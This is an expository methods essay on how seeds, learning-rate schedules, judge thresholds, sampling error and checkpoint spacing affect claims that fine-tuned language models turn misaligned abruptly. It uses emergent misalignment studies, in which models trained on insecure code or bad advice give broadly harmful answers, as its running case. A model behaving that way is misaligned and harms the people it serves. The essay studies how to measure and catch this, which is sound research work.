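# Random seeds, hyperparameter sweeps and checkpoint spacing in fine-tuning experiments on sudden behavioural change

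## What a claim of sudden behavioural change asserts

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill or style it lacks. Researchers who fine-tune on narrow data, such as a few thousand pieces of insecure code, have found that the model's behaviour sometimes changes on subjects the data doesn't cover. Some also report that the change happens abruptly, at an identifiable point partway through training. It is harder to show that a change was abrupt than that it occurred, because the evidence for abruptness depends on the run's settings, how often researchers measured the model during training, and whether they repeated the experiment.

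### The parts of a fine-tuning run

At each step of a run, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how poorly the model predicts the desired answers (the loss), and moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) made one pass through 5,400 examples of code in batches of 128, which took 43 steps. They saved a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, every five steps. Researchers can measure a model's past behaviour only at steps where they kept a checkpoint, so they could measure it at about eight points in each of these runs.

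The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the schedule sets how that rate changes over the run. Many schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero, and end with a decay. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to block unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, uses a rate that starts at 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and falls linearly to zero in its single-pass runs. Its longer runs hold the rate constant at half that starting value, so the total movement over their first pass through the data is roughly the same as in the single-pass runs. Halfway through that pass, however, the decaying schedule has applied three quarters of its summed learning rate for the pass and the constant one only half, so the same behaviour could appear at different steps even if the model eventually learns the same things.

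Most of these experiments leave the original weights frozen and train a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices added alongside them. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ sets the adapter's size and limits how many independent directions the update can have; $\alpha$ scales its effect. The saving is large: for a square matrix 5,120 wide, a rank-32 adapter trains about 1.25% as many numbers as the matrix contains. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$, so the product $BA$ entered the model multiplied by two.

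Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so the adapter has no effect before the first training step. A seed is the number from which the program derives its random choices, chiefly the starting values of $A$ and the order of the training examples. Two runs with different seeds therefore behave identically at the start and diverge during training.

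Researchers measure behaviour by asking a checkpoint a fixed set of questions, sampling many answers, and using a second language model, called a judge, to score each answer. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The behaviour rate is the share of answers at one checkpoint that meet such a rule.

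That number is uncertain because it depends on how answers are scored. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored the same answers with different judges and different treatment of scores that fall exactly on the threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned only on narrow bad data gives broadly harmful or hostile answers. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and got harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes their control, in which they fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad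 misalignment largely disappeared. The usual control today is the same model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, train the control model on aligned answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and seed, so that only the answers differ. They also define the effect more strictly than most, requiring that the bad behaviour appear on prompts and in content outside the training domain and that it not be a mere loss of capability. By that definition, a model that learns from bad medical advice to give more bad medical advice does not show emergent misalignment.

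### Four premises in one sentence

Suppose a paper states that a model underwent a transition at step 200. The sentence packs together four premises:

1. The behaviour rate changed.
2. The change took up only a short part of the run.
3. It recurs when someone repeats the run.
4. Neither the schedule, nor the measure, nor a surface feature of the data produced it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and different evidence counts against each.

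The claim that the rate of a behaviour changed at all can be refuted by showing that the difference is no larger than sampling noise or, less obviously, that a control changed just as much. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code and, as a control, on an educational version of it, then sampled 400 answers from each run. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the insecure-code runs gave 1.8% to 5.2% and the educational runs gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Insecure code therefore had an effect relative to the original model, but none that the judge could detect relative to the control. Gupta and colleagues found something similar with odd but harmless data. After they trained a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. The two experiments used different judges and models, so their percentages are not directly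 comparable, but a rise from zero to five per cent clearly needs to be compared with a control before anyone attributes it to the bad data.

For a change to count as short, the checkpoints between "before" and "after" have to show that it was. The claim fails if they show a steady climb, or if they are so far apart that a steady climb would fit between them. Smooth curves can also look sudden. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives a lower bound on the early loss of alignment that grows with the fourth power of training time, and offers this as the explanation for safety failures that look abrupt. A curve that follows the fourth power exactly has covered only about 6% of its rise halfway through the run, so on a plot it looks flat and then steep. Yet its climb from 10% to 90% of the total takes 41% of the run, which is too long to count as a short change.

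Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most of their runs misalignment grew logarithmically as the training loss fell. In some runs the loss dropped fast and then levelled off. If behaviour tracks loss in this way, a jump plotted against training steps may only reflect a period when the loss was falling quickly.

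Testing whether a sudden change recurs requires repeated runs that differ only in seed. Repeats that stay flat or drift upwards slowly count against recurrence. Repeats that jump at widely scattered steps support the claim that a sudden transition occurs, but not that it occurs "at step 200". This is a live problem for emergent misalignment, where Schreiber and Goldstein found three open models that showed a significant effect under only one of two seeds. Averaging across seeds does not solve it, because ten abrupt curves with scattered onsets average to a gentle slope that describes none of the runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the study of training dynamics, that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the differences between seeds as noise. But those differences are part of the answer when the question is whether and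 when something happens.

The last premise can fail in three ways. If the learning-rate schedule produced the jump, the jump will move when the schedule moves, for example by always following the end of warmup, or plotting the curve against the summed learning rate will flatten the jump.

A measure with a threshold can show a jump even when the underlying behaviour changes gradually. If every answer's alignment score fell evenly from 40 to 20 over a run, the share of answers below 30 would stay at zero for the first half and then jump to 100%. Real answers vary in score, which makes the jump less abrupt, but judges also score coarsely. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. Researchers can test for a threshold effect by plotting a continuous measure, such as the average score or the probability the model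 assigns to a fixed harmful answer, and checking whether the sharp change remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases of sudden emergence but not others, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures.

Surface features of the data are the easiest of the three to overlook. Rao and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. It recovered within 40 examples and stayed aligned through a second round of risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

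### How far the claim reaches

The same sentence about step 200 can also be read as claims of very different strength. The weakest is that this run changed abruptly. One well-measured run can support that, because the claim covers only what happened in one series of checkpoints. A stronger claim is that the recipe, meaning a given model, dataset and group of settings, reliably produces an abrupt change, and testing that takes many seeds. The strongest is that this kind of training produces abrupt changes across recipes, and testing that also requires varying the models, datasets, adapter ranks and schedules.

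Papers easily slip from one claim to the next, often between the results and the abstract. Testing many models and datasets does not make up for missing repeats. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, which is good evidence about how widely emergent misalignment occurs. But they ran each of the 104 combinations only once, and they note that their error bars leave out variation between seeds. They also compared finished models with starting ones, so their results don't show whether the change was abrupt.

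A behavioural change that occurs reliably under one training recipe may not occur under another. The usual example is grokking, in which a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples and only much later, often in a sharp jump, becomes accurate on new ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that researchers can produce grokking on small algorithmic datasets, but attempts to find it in realistic settings have so far failed. We can't tell from runs on a single recipe whether sudden misalignment is similarly limited.

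Gupta and colleagues draw a distinction, independent of the one above, between evidence of what a model does, of what that behaviour causes, and of why it happens. If runs with fifty different seeds all jumped at the same step, that would be excellent evidence of what the model does, but it would not show that some mechanism inside the model had switched on, because showing that would require intervening on the mechanism.

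### Behaviour and internals can part company

A reported transition may be in the model's answers, its weights or its internal activity. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. In grokking, the circuit responsible for the correct general solution grows gradually during a long plateau in accuracy, and accuracy jumps only once that circuit outweighs the memorised answers.

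Fine-tuning experiments have found internal differences and sharp internal changes without a corresponding change in behaviour. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushes the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the first step on the educational version of the same code. The difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared, but it had the same sign in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. After 375 steps, the judged answers still did not separate the two datasets. Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights were moving, which earlier work had reported turning sharply at the onset of misalignment. They saw a spike near step 200 in one phase of training but no matching change in the answers. The measure also oscillated throughout, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

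Researchers cannot use an internal signal to date a behavioural change, or even to establish that one occurred, until someone has shown that the signal and the behaviour change together in the runs being studied. Anyone who reports a transition has to name the quantity that changed.

### Why the answer matters

Two low-effort safeguards depend on these premises: stopping training after the model has learned its task but before the bad behaviour appears, and testing checkpoints during the run so that researchers can intervene when the behaviour rate starts to climb. Both work well when the rate rises gradually, because there is time to notice the change. If the rise is abrupt but happens at a predictable step, researchers can still use a pilot run to decide when to stop. If the timing also varies from seed to seed, a pilot run is a poor guide, and a clean result at one checkpoint offers little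 assurance about the next.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, how well early stopping worked depended on the fine-tuning recipe. Among the seven runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, early stopping avoided it in five while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared earlier, about 39% of the way through training on average, and no stopping point in any model avoided it while keeping that much task performance.

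## Defining onset and sharpness from noisy measurements

To stop a run before a behaviour appears, researchers need to know the training step at which it appears, but a smooth curve does not identify a single step. Even in a steep rise, the start, midpoint and end may be dozens of steps apart. Researchers have to choose a rule for defining onset and apply it to measured rates that contain sampling error. The choice of rule and the sampling error can each shift the estimated onset by more than ten steps in a run of 300.

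### An invented run

With real models nobody knows the true curve, so it is hard to say how far a given rule misses. Suppose instead that a fine-tuning run lasts 300 steps and that the true behaviour rate after step $s$ is

$$p(s) = 0.01 + \frac{0.29}{1 + e^{-(s-120)/6}}.$$

The rate starts at 1%, because a judge occasionally marks an ordinary answer as misaligned, and levels off at 30%. It is halfway through its rise at step 120. The 6 in the exponent sets the steepness. The rate completes 10% of its rise at step 107 and 90% at step 133, a width of about 26 steps ($12 \ln 9$), or 9% of the run. A control run on harmless data stays at 1%.

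At each checkpoint the researchers ask both models the same eight questions and sample 50 answers to each, for a total of 400 answers per model. Nadaf used the same numbers with a real model. We ignore checkpoint spacing for now and assume that the researchers can evaluate any step.

### Rules for dating the onset

The simplest rule defines onset as the step at which the rate reaches a fixed threshold. Setting $p(s) = 0.05$ gives $s = 120 + 6\ln(0.04/0.25)$, or step 109. The choice of 5% is arbitrary, however, and a threshold of 25% gives step 129. A fixed threshold also makes the measured onset depend on the size of the change as well as its timing. A second run with the same midpoint and steepness that levelled off at 10% would cross 5% at step 119, ten steps after the first run. If it levelled off at 4%, it would have no onset under this rule.

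Defining the onset as the step where the rate has completed half of its rise avoids that problem, since it gives step 120 for all of these runs. But the rule requires the final level, which researchers learn only once the curve has flattened. If training had stopped at step 125, with the rate at 21% and still climbing, the rule would have given step 116. It is also odd to call the halfway point the onset, since roughly one answer in six is already misaligned by then.

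Many researchers prefer to ask when the model first differs significantly from its control. For two samples of $n$ answers each, with measured rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ and an average rate $\bar p$, the usual two-proportion test computes

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_0}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

and counts the difference as significant at the 5% level if $z$ is beyond ±1.96. With 400 answers from each model and four misaligned ones from the control, the fine-tuned model needs twelve. Its expected count reaches twelve at about step 104. With 50 answers from each model it needs a rate of about 10%, which it reaches near step 115. (One per cent of 50 is half an answer, so a real control sample would contain none or one, and the date would shift by a few steps either way.) The model and its training are identical in the two cases, yet the onset has moved by eleven steps.

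This date keeps moving earlier as more answers are collected. With 4,000 answers per checkpoint the test reaches significance near step 96, and with 40,000 near step 88, because the true curve rises very gradually from the baseline and larger samples can detect smaller departures from it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study that predicts misalignment from training data, had the same problem, since with 200 paired questions a shift of about half a percentage point could count as significant. It therefore requires a minimum effect size as well as significance. Doing the same in a dating rule means bringing back a fixed threshold and using the test to guard against noise.

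| Rule | Onset in the invented run |
|---|---|
| First significant difference, 4,000 answers | step 96 |
| First significant difference, 400 answers | step 104 |
| Fixed threshold of 5% | step 109 |
| First significant difference, 50 answers | step 115 |
| Half of the rise | step 120 |
| Fixed threshold of 25% | step 129 |
| 99% of the rise | step 148 |

The rule in the last row is modelled on one from research on grokking. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) train small networks to add numbers modulo 97 and define onset as the first step at which accuracy on unseen sums crosses 99%. Across nine runs with the same weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, the mean onset was 3,398 steps and the standard deviation 361. By 99%, a network has almost finished changing, so this "onset" falls at the end of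 the transition. It is not comparable with an onset from a significance test, even for the same run.

Wang and colleagues also needed to separate grokking from ordinary early learning. Runs with twice the weight decay reached 99% by step 1,528 on average, and the slowest of them finished well before the fastest run in the other group. They put the dividing line in the gap between the two groups and acknowledge that they chose it after seeing the data. A line chosen this way is reasonable for labelling these runs, but it can't also serve as evidence that there are two kinds of run. The label of any new run that landed in the gap would depend on an arbitrary choice.

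### The error in a measured rate

If the answers are independent of one another, a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ answers has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

With 400 answers, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points at the start of the invented run, 1.8 at the midpoint and 2.3 at the final level. Dividing it by the slope of the curve gives the timing uncertainty in steps. At the midpoint, the rate rises 1.2 points per step, so one standard error corresponds to about 1.5 steps. At the 25% threshold, the curve is flatter and the standard error is larger, so the crossing point is uncertain by about three steps.

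Sharpness is harder to measure than onset because it depends on two points, both where the curve is relatively flat. If the researchers read the width off the checkpoints nearest to 10% and 90% of the rise, its standard error is between five and six steps, for a true width of 26. With 50 answers per checkpoint, the standard error rises to about 16 steps. They could still locate the midpoint to within four or five steps, but they could hardly tell a width of 26 from one of 10 or 42. Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints gives a better estimate but requires assuming the curve's shape.

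These figures understate the uncertainty, because answers to the same question are not independent. A question about ruling the world may elicit hostile answers when a question about boredom does not. Suppose that at step 120 two of the eight questions each get a misaligned answer 62% of the time and the other six never do. The overall rate is still 15.5%, but if the eight questions are treated as a sample of all the questions one might have asked, the standard error is about 10 percentage points instead of 1.8.

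Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the extra error comes from. With $Q$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{Q}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variation in the true rate from question to question and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variation among answers to one question. More answers per question shrink only the second term, which is already negligible in the example. Only more questions shrink the first. On existing benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that standard errors that allow for the grouping could be three times as large as those that ignore it. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the better design in this respect, with 240 prompts and three completions of each.

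In Nadaf's results, 5.25% of one fine-tuned model's 400 answers to eight questions were misaligned. If all the answers had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 7%. Nadaf treats the question as the independent unit, and with only eight questions the interval runs from 0% to 15.25%.

Which error matters depends on the claim. If researchers put the same eight questions to every checkpoint, stable differences between questions don't add noise between checkpoints, so the binomial error is a fair guide to when the rate on those eight questions rose. But a claim about when the model became *broadly* misaligned also covers questions that weren't asked, and the rate on another eight might have risen thirty steps later. Pairing similarly helps in the comparison with the control. Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which removes the variation that the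 two models share.

Running an evaluation twice on the same model gives a direct measure of its noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, using 30 questions in six paraphrases each and treating the question as the unit of analysis. On a test of self-interested behaviour, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, although nothing had changed. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the expected rate of about one in twenty. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label, so most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers.

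That kind of consistency doesn't rule out bias. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in different ways, the rates fell on both sides of a 5% threshold.

Kaplan also states how large a change the evaluation would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The detection rate matters for onset. At step 104 in the invented run, the expected count only just meets the requirement, so the test has about an even chance of reaching significance. That chance rises to 80% at step 107. With 50 answers, it doesn't reach 80% until step 121, after half of the rise is over.

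### False alarms over many checkpoints

Searching for the first significant checkpoint means running many tests, each of which can give a false positive. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level shows a rise 2.5% of the time and a fall equally often. The invented run barely moves before step 90. If the researchers test it every ten steps up to that point, with fresh answers from both models each time, they have about a 20% chance of at least one false rise. If they test it after every step, the chance is about 90%. Testing more often makes a false onset more likely unless they correct for the number of tests.

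A fixed threshold produces fewer false onsets when the sample is large. If the true rate of misaligned answers is 1%, a sample of 400 answers almost never reaches a 5% threshold. A sample of 50 reaches it with only three misaligned answers, which happens by chance 1.4% of the time. Over the nine checkpoints up to step 90, the chance of a false onset is 12%.

There are two conventions for handling crossings in noisy data. First passage takes the earliest checkpoint above the line, even if the next one falls back below it. A sustained crossing requires the rate to stay above the line for a set number of consecutive checkpoints. Requiring two significant checkpoints in a row cuts the 90% chance above to about 5%. This helps less if researchers compare every checkpoint with a single control sample, because a sample that happens to be low biases every comparison in the same direction. Researchers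 also need to say whether the onset is the first or the last checkpoint of the streak.

Wang and colleagues give a real example of the trade-off, using an alarm meant to go off before grokking. They compute it from the probabilities the network gives to correct answers. When a single reading above five times the baseline triggered the alarm, it went off in all five runs that grokked, but also in 11 of the 12 that did not. Requiring two consecutive readings above ten times the baseline caught four of the five and reduced the false alarms to six. The stricter rule raised the threshold as well as requiring a second reading, so the drop in false alarms can't be credited to persistence alone. On another group of seeds, the stricter rule never triggered the alarm, though five of those runs grokked.

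The alternative is to correct the tests themselves. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including any the user might have left out of the report. Holm's method takes the results from strongest to weakest and divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests still undecided. With checkpoints every ten steps in the invented run, the 20 from step 110 onwards pass easily, and any earlier one must then reach significance at the 0.5% level. This raises the required rate from 2.9% to 4.2% and moves the estimated onset only slightly, from step 104 to about 107.

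The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the expected share of false results among those counted as significant. It suits onset dating less well because one false result is enough to put the onset in the wrong place, and with 20 genuine results, a 5% share allows about one.

### When the measure creates the jump

The way researchers score answers can also make a rate rise abruptly, and collecting more answers doesn't prevent this. The best-known version of this argument concerns model size rather than training time. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", tasks at which small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring produced many of these jumps.

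Suppose a model's chance $q$ of getting one token right improves smoothly with size. If a task requires $L$ correct tokens and gives no partial credit, the model succeeds with probability roughly $q^L$. As $q$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in even steps, success on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect, because the score on a question stays at zero while the right option becomes more likely, then jumps to one when that option becomes the most likely. A small test set exaggerates both effects, because low but rising success rates show up as zero. The same thing happens at the bottom of the invented curve, where a sample of 50 answers contains no misaligned ones 61% of the time.

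Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact matching. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators had listed.

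Their closest parallel to a judge with a cut-off is an image compression experiment. They trained networks of increasing size to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly. But for some cut-offs, the share of pictures with an error below the cut-off rose sharply at a certain size.

Counting the answers that score below 30 on alignment has the same form, and it can add more sharpness when the scores scatter less. Suppose the average score falls in a straight line from 80 to 10 over 300 steps, and individual scores are normally distributed around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share below 30 climbs from 10% to 90% while the average falls by $2.56\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, that takes 110 steps, or about a third of the run. For the rise to take only 26 steps, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.4 points, so nearly all answers at a given checkpoint would have almost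 the same score. A cut-off applied to a steady drift therefore explains moderately steep curves much better than very steep ones. Researchers can check whether it explains theirs by plotting the distribution of scores at a few checkpoints.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and plotted performance on twelve tasks against the training loss. On four of the tasks, including the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, the models began to do better than guessing only when the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, the turning point remained when they used two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities).

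That is good evidence that a continuous score doesn't always remove a threshold. It is weaker evidence for sharpness, because performance climbs gradually beyond the turning point. The curve has a corner, which marks a real onset but not a short transition. The Brier score had also begun to improve before the corner. Du and colleagues discount this because the Brier score can improve without any gain on the task, but the choice between two continuous scores still affects when improvement appears to begin. Schaeffer and colleagues never denied that some abilities might appear abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the dispute and concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and the course of learning, which means each case has to be judged on its own evidence.

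In fine-tuning experiments, that evidence should include a continuous measure beside the rate. Nadaf takes a fixed misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and a fixed aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length to each of $N$ questions $q_i$, and tracks the margin

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\right].$$

The margin involves no sampling, judge or cut-off, but a rise in it is ambiguous because the misaligned answers may have become more likely or the aligned ones may only have become less likely. The margin also rose, on average, in Nadaf's control runs on educational code, so a jump in the margin needs a control as much as a jump in the rate does.

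Schreiber and Goldstein classify models by average alignment score and report that the proportion of misaligned answers gives identical classifications. This supports their findings about which models became misaligned. It is weaker evidence of how abruptly they changed, because two measures can both show a change but produce curves of different steepness.

A finer score doesn't help if the test conditions hide part of the change. Kaplan took a model that can reason before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, varying the share of harmful examples. With reasoning on, self-interested behaviour showed no detectable change up to a share of 75%, then worsened by about 9 points at 90%. Up to 75%, scoring by a judge on a seven-point scale revealed no more than a yes-or-no classifier did. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned weights got steadily worse, by 5 points at a harmful share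 of 25%, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. This experiment varied the share of harmful data rather than the training step, but testing a series of checkpoints only with reasoning on could miss the early part of a gradual change in the same way.

### The effect of a logarithmic axis

Plots of training often use a logarithmic axis, which compresses late changes by giving steps 10 to 100 as much room as steps 100 to 1,000. The transition in the invented run covers 9% of a linear axis, but only $\ln(133/107)/\ln 300$, or about 4%, of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 300. Even a rate that rises linearly throughout the run appears to take off late, because the middle 80% of its rise takes up 80% of a linear axis but only 39% of a logarithmic one, at the right-hand end.

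A logarithmic step axis makes early changes look slower than they would on a linear axis, and later changes look sharper. A 26-step rise between steps 4 and 30, for example, would spread over 35% of the logarithmic axis and look gradual. For a run of $S$ steps, the crossover is near step $S/\ln S$, which is step 53 here.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, observe that most earlier studies showed transitions only after taking the logarithm of compute or training steps. They looked for one on a linear axis, in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on the works of Shakespeare. Several measures, including average word length and the balance of real to invented words, shifted together early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. A transition can therefore be visible without a logarithmic axis, at least in a tiny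 model that is learning to spell. A fine-tuning study can address the concern about axis choice more simply by reporting the transition's width in steps and as a share of the run, because neither number depends on how the results are plotted.

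## How closely checkpoints must be spaced

The onset rules above assume that researchers can evaluate the model at any step, but they have only the saved checkpoints. If the behaviour is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, it may have begun at any step in between, so a gap of $d$ steps leaves the onset uncertain by up to $d$ steps. Statisticians call such an onset interval-censored, and they treat it differently from one known exactly when they compare runs.

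In the invented run, whose midpoint is step 120, researchers who evaluate every 25 steps find a rate of about 2% at step 100, 21% at step 125 and 30% at step 150. The rate therefore passed the halfway mark between steps 100 and 125. If every step in that gap is equally likely to be the midpoint, the uncertainty has a standard deviation of $d/\sqrt{12}$, where $d$ is the checkpoint spacing, or about 7 steps. Sampling error from 400 answers adds only about 1.5 steps at the midpoint. The two errors are equal at a spacing of about five steps. Below that, closer checkpoints barely improve the estimate of the midpoint unless researchers also sample more answers at each one.

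Wide checkpoint spacing also hides differences between onset rules. With checkpoints every 25 steps, the rules that put the onset at steps 104, 109 and 120 all give the same interval.

How sharp the change looks depends partly on which steps have checkpoints. At a spacing of 50 steps, the measured rate is 1% at step 50, 2% at step 100, and 30% at steps 150 and 200. With 400 answers per checkpoint, the 2% is not significantly different from the control, so the plot shows a jump between two flat lines. If the checkpoints had been at steps 25, 75, 125 and 175, the researchers would have measured 21% at step 125, and the plot would have shown a bend.

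### Telling a steep curve from a step

Suppose the rate only ever rises, and let $W$ be its width. Let $k$ be the number of evaluated checkpoints that fall inside the stretch from 10% to 90% of the rise. The first and last of them are $(k-1)d$ steps apart, so the width is at least that. The nearest checkpoints outside the stretch are $(k+1)d$ steps apart and enclose it, so the width is at most that:

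$$(k-1)\,d \;\le\; W \;\le\; (k+1)\,d.$$

When no checkpoint falls inside the rise, the lower limit on its duration is zero and the upper limit is $d$. Checkpoints 50 steps apart can therefore show that the invented run's rise took less than 50 steps, a sixth of the run, but not that it was instantaneous.

A single checkpoint inside the rise rules out a jump between checkpoints, but the lower limit on the width of the rise is still zero, because a very steep rise could have been under way at exactly that step. Two checkpoints make the lower limit positive. Three put the width between $2d$ and $4d$, where $d$ is the checkpoint spacing, so researchers know it to within a factor of two. To be sure of three wherever the grid falls, they need a spacing of no more than a third of the width, or about 9 steps in the invented run, where the true width is 26 steps. A spacing of 10 also happens to work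 in that run, because steps 110, 120 and 130 all fall inside the rise, and it puts the width between 20 and 40 steps.

Sampling error makes the number of checkpoints inside the rise uncertain. At step 130 the true rate is 25.4%, and the rise is 90% complete at 27.1%. With 400 answers, that difference is less than one standard error, so researchers could easily class the checkpoint as outside the rise. A fourth checkpoint gives some protection against this, so three or four inside the rise is a reasonable rule of thumb.

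How closely checkpoints must be spaced depends on the claim. Fairly wide gaps are enough to show that a change took up a small part of the run, because this requires only an upper limit on how long the change lasted. Reporting its actual length, or showing that a steep rise was continuous, requires several checkpoints during the change. The length of the run also matters, since a gap of only five steps is 12% of a 43-step run.

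### Even, logarithmic and adaptive grids

The rule of thumb is circular, since researchers have to know the width of the change before they can choose the spacing. One way around this is to space checkpoints evenly and closely throughout the run. With a checkpoint every nine steps, the hypothetical run needs 33 checkpoints, and about 30 of them fall where the behaviour is barely changing.

Logarithmic grids multiply the step number by a constant each time. They suit long pretraining runs in which a change might come at step 50 or step 50,000, because the gap is always the same fraction of the training so far. They are a poor fit for the invented run, where doubling the step each time would put the checkpoints around the rise at steps 64, 128 and 256. Only step 128 is inside the rise, so its width could be anything up to 192 steps. For a gap of nine steps near step 120, each checkpoint would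 have to come 7.5% later than the one before, which takes more than 50 checkpoints, about 40 of them before the rise begins.

Researchers who know roughly when changes happen can save checkpoints more often around those times. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small models on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. The models learned most tasks early, when checkpoints were closest together. One model learned the hardest multiplication task much later, at step 54,000, and another at step 56,000. Checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart by then, so each figure is uncertain by that much, and the two differ by only one checkpoint.

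Uneven checkpoint spacing also changes what a rule that counts checkpoints requires. Billa dates a capability to the first step at which accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints. Accuracy must therefore hold for 200 steps early in training but 4,000 near the end, where a dip lasting 1,000 steps could fall between checkpoints and be missed. Stating the requirement in training steps keeps the required duration the same throughout training.

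### Scanning first, then retraining

A better way to put checkpoints where the change is, when nobody knows where that will be, is to train twice. For the invented run, the procedure would be:

1. Train once from a fixed seed. Evaluate every 25 steps, and at each of those steps also record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the weights that changes if even one weight differs.
2. Find where the rate moves, which here is between steps 100 and 150.
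3. Train again from the same seed with identical data order and settings, and save a checkpoint every five steps in that stretch.
4. Compare the hashes at steps 100, 125 and 150 with those from the first run, and stop if any of them differs.
5. Evaluate the new checkpoints.

Steps 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130 now fall inside the rise, so it is between 20 and 30 steps wide. The researchers have evaluated 20 checkpoints in all, compared with 60 for an even grid at the same spacing, but this required half a run of extra training.

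Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used this method on small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. The first pass covered 30,000 steps and recorded the losses, accuracies, size of the weights and a hash every 100 steps, but saved no models. Truong then used a rule fixed in advance to pick 145 points across 20 runs, retrained each run from its seed, and saved the model only at those points. Each time, Truong checked the hash, training loss and weight size against the first pass and aborted the run if any of them differed.

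All the steps Truong chose had been scanned, so each saved model had its own hash to match. Checkpoints added between scanned steps have no hash to match, so researchers have to rely on the hashes on either side. This is safe enough, because a run that had diverged in between would be very unlikely to return to exactly the same weights.

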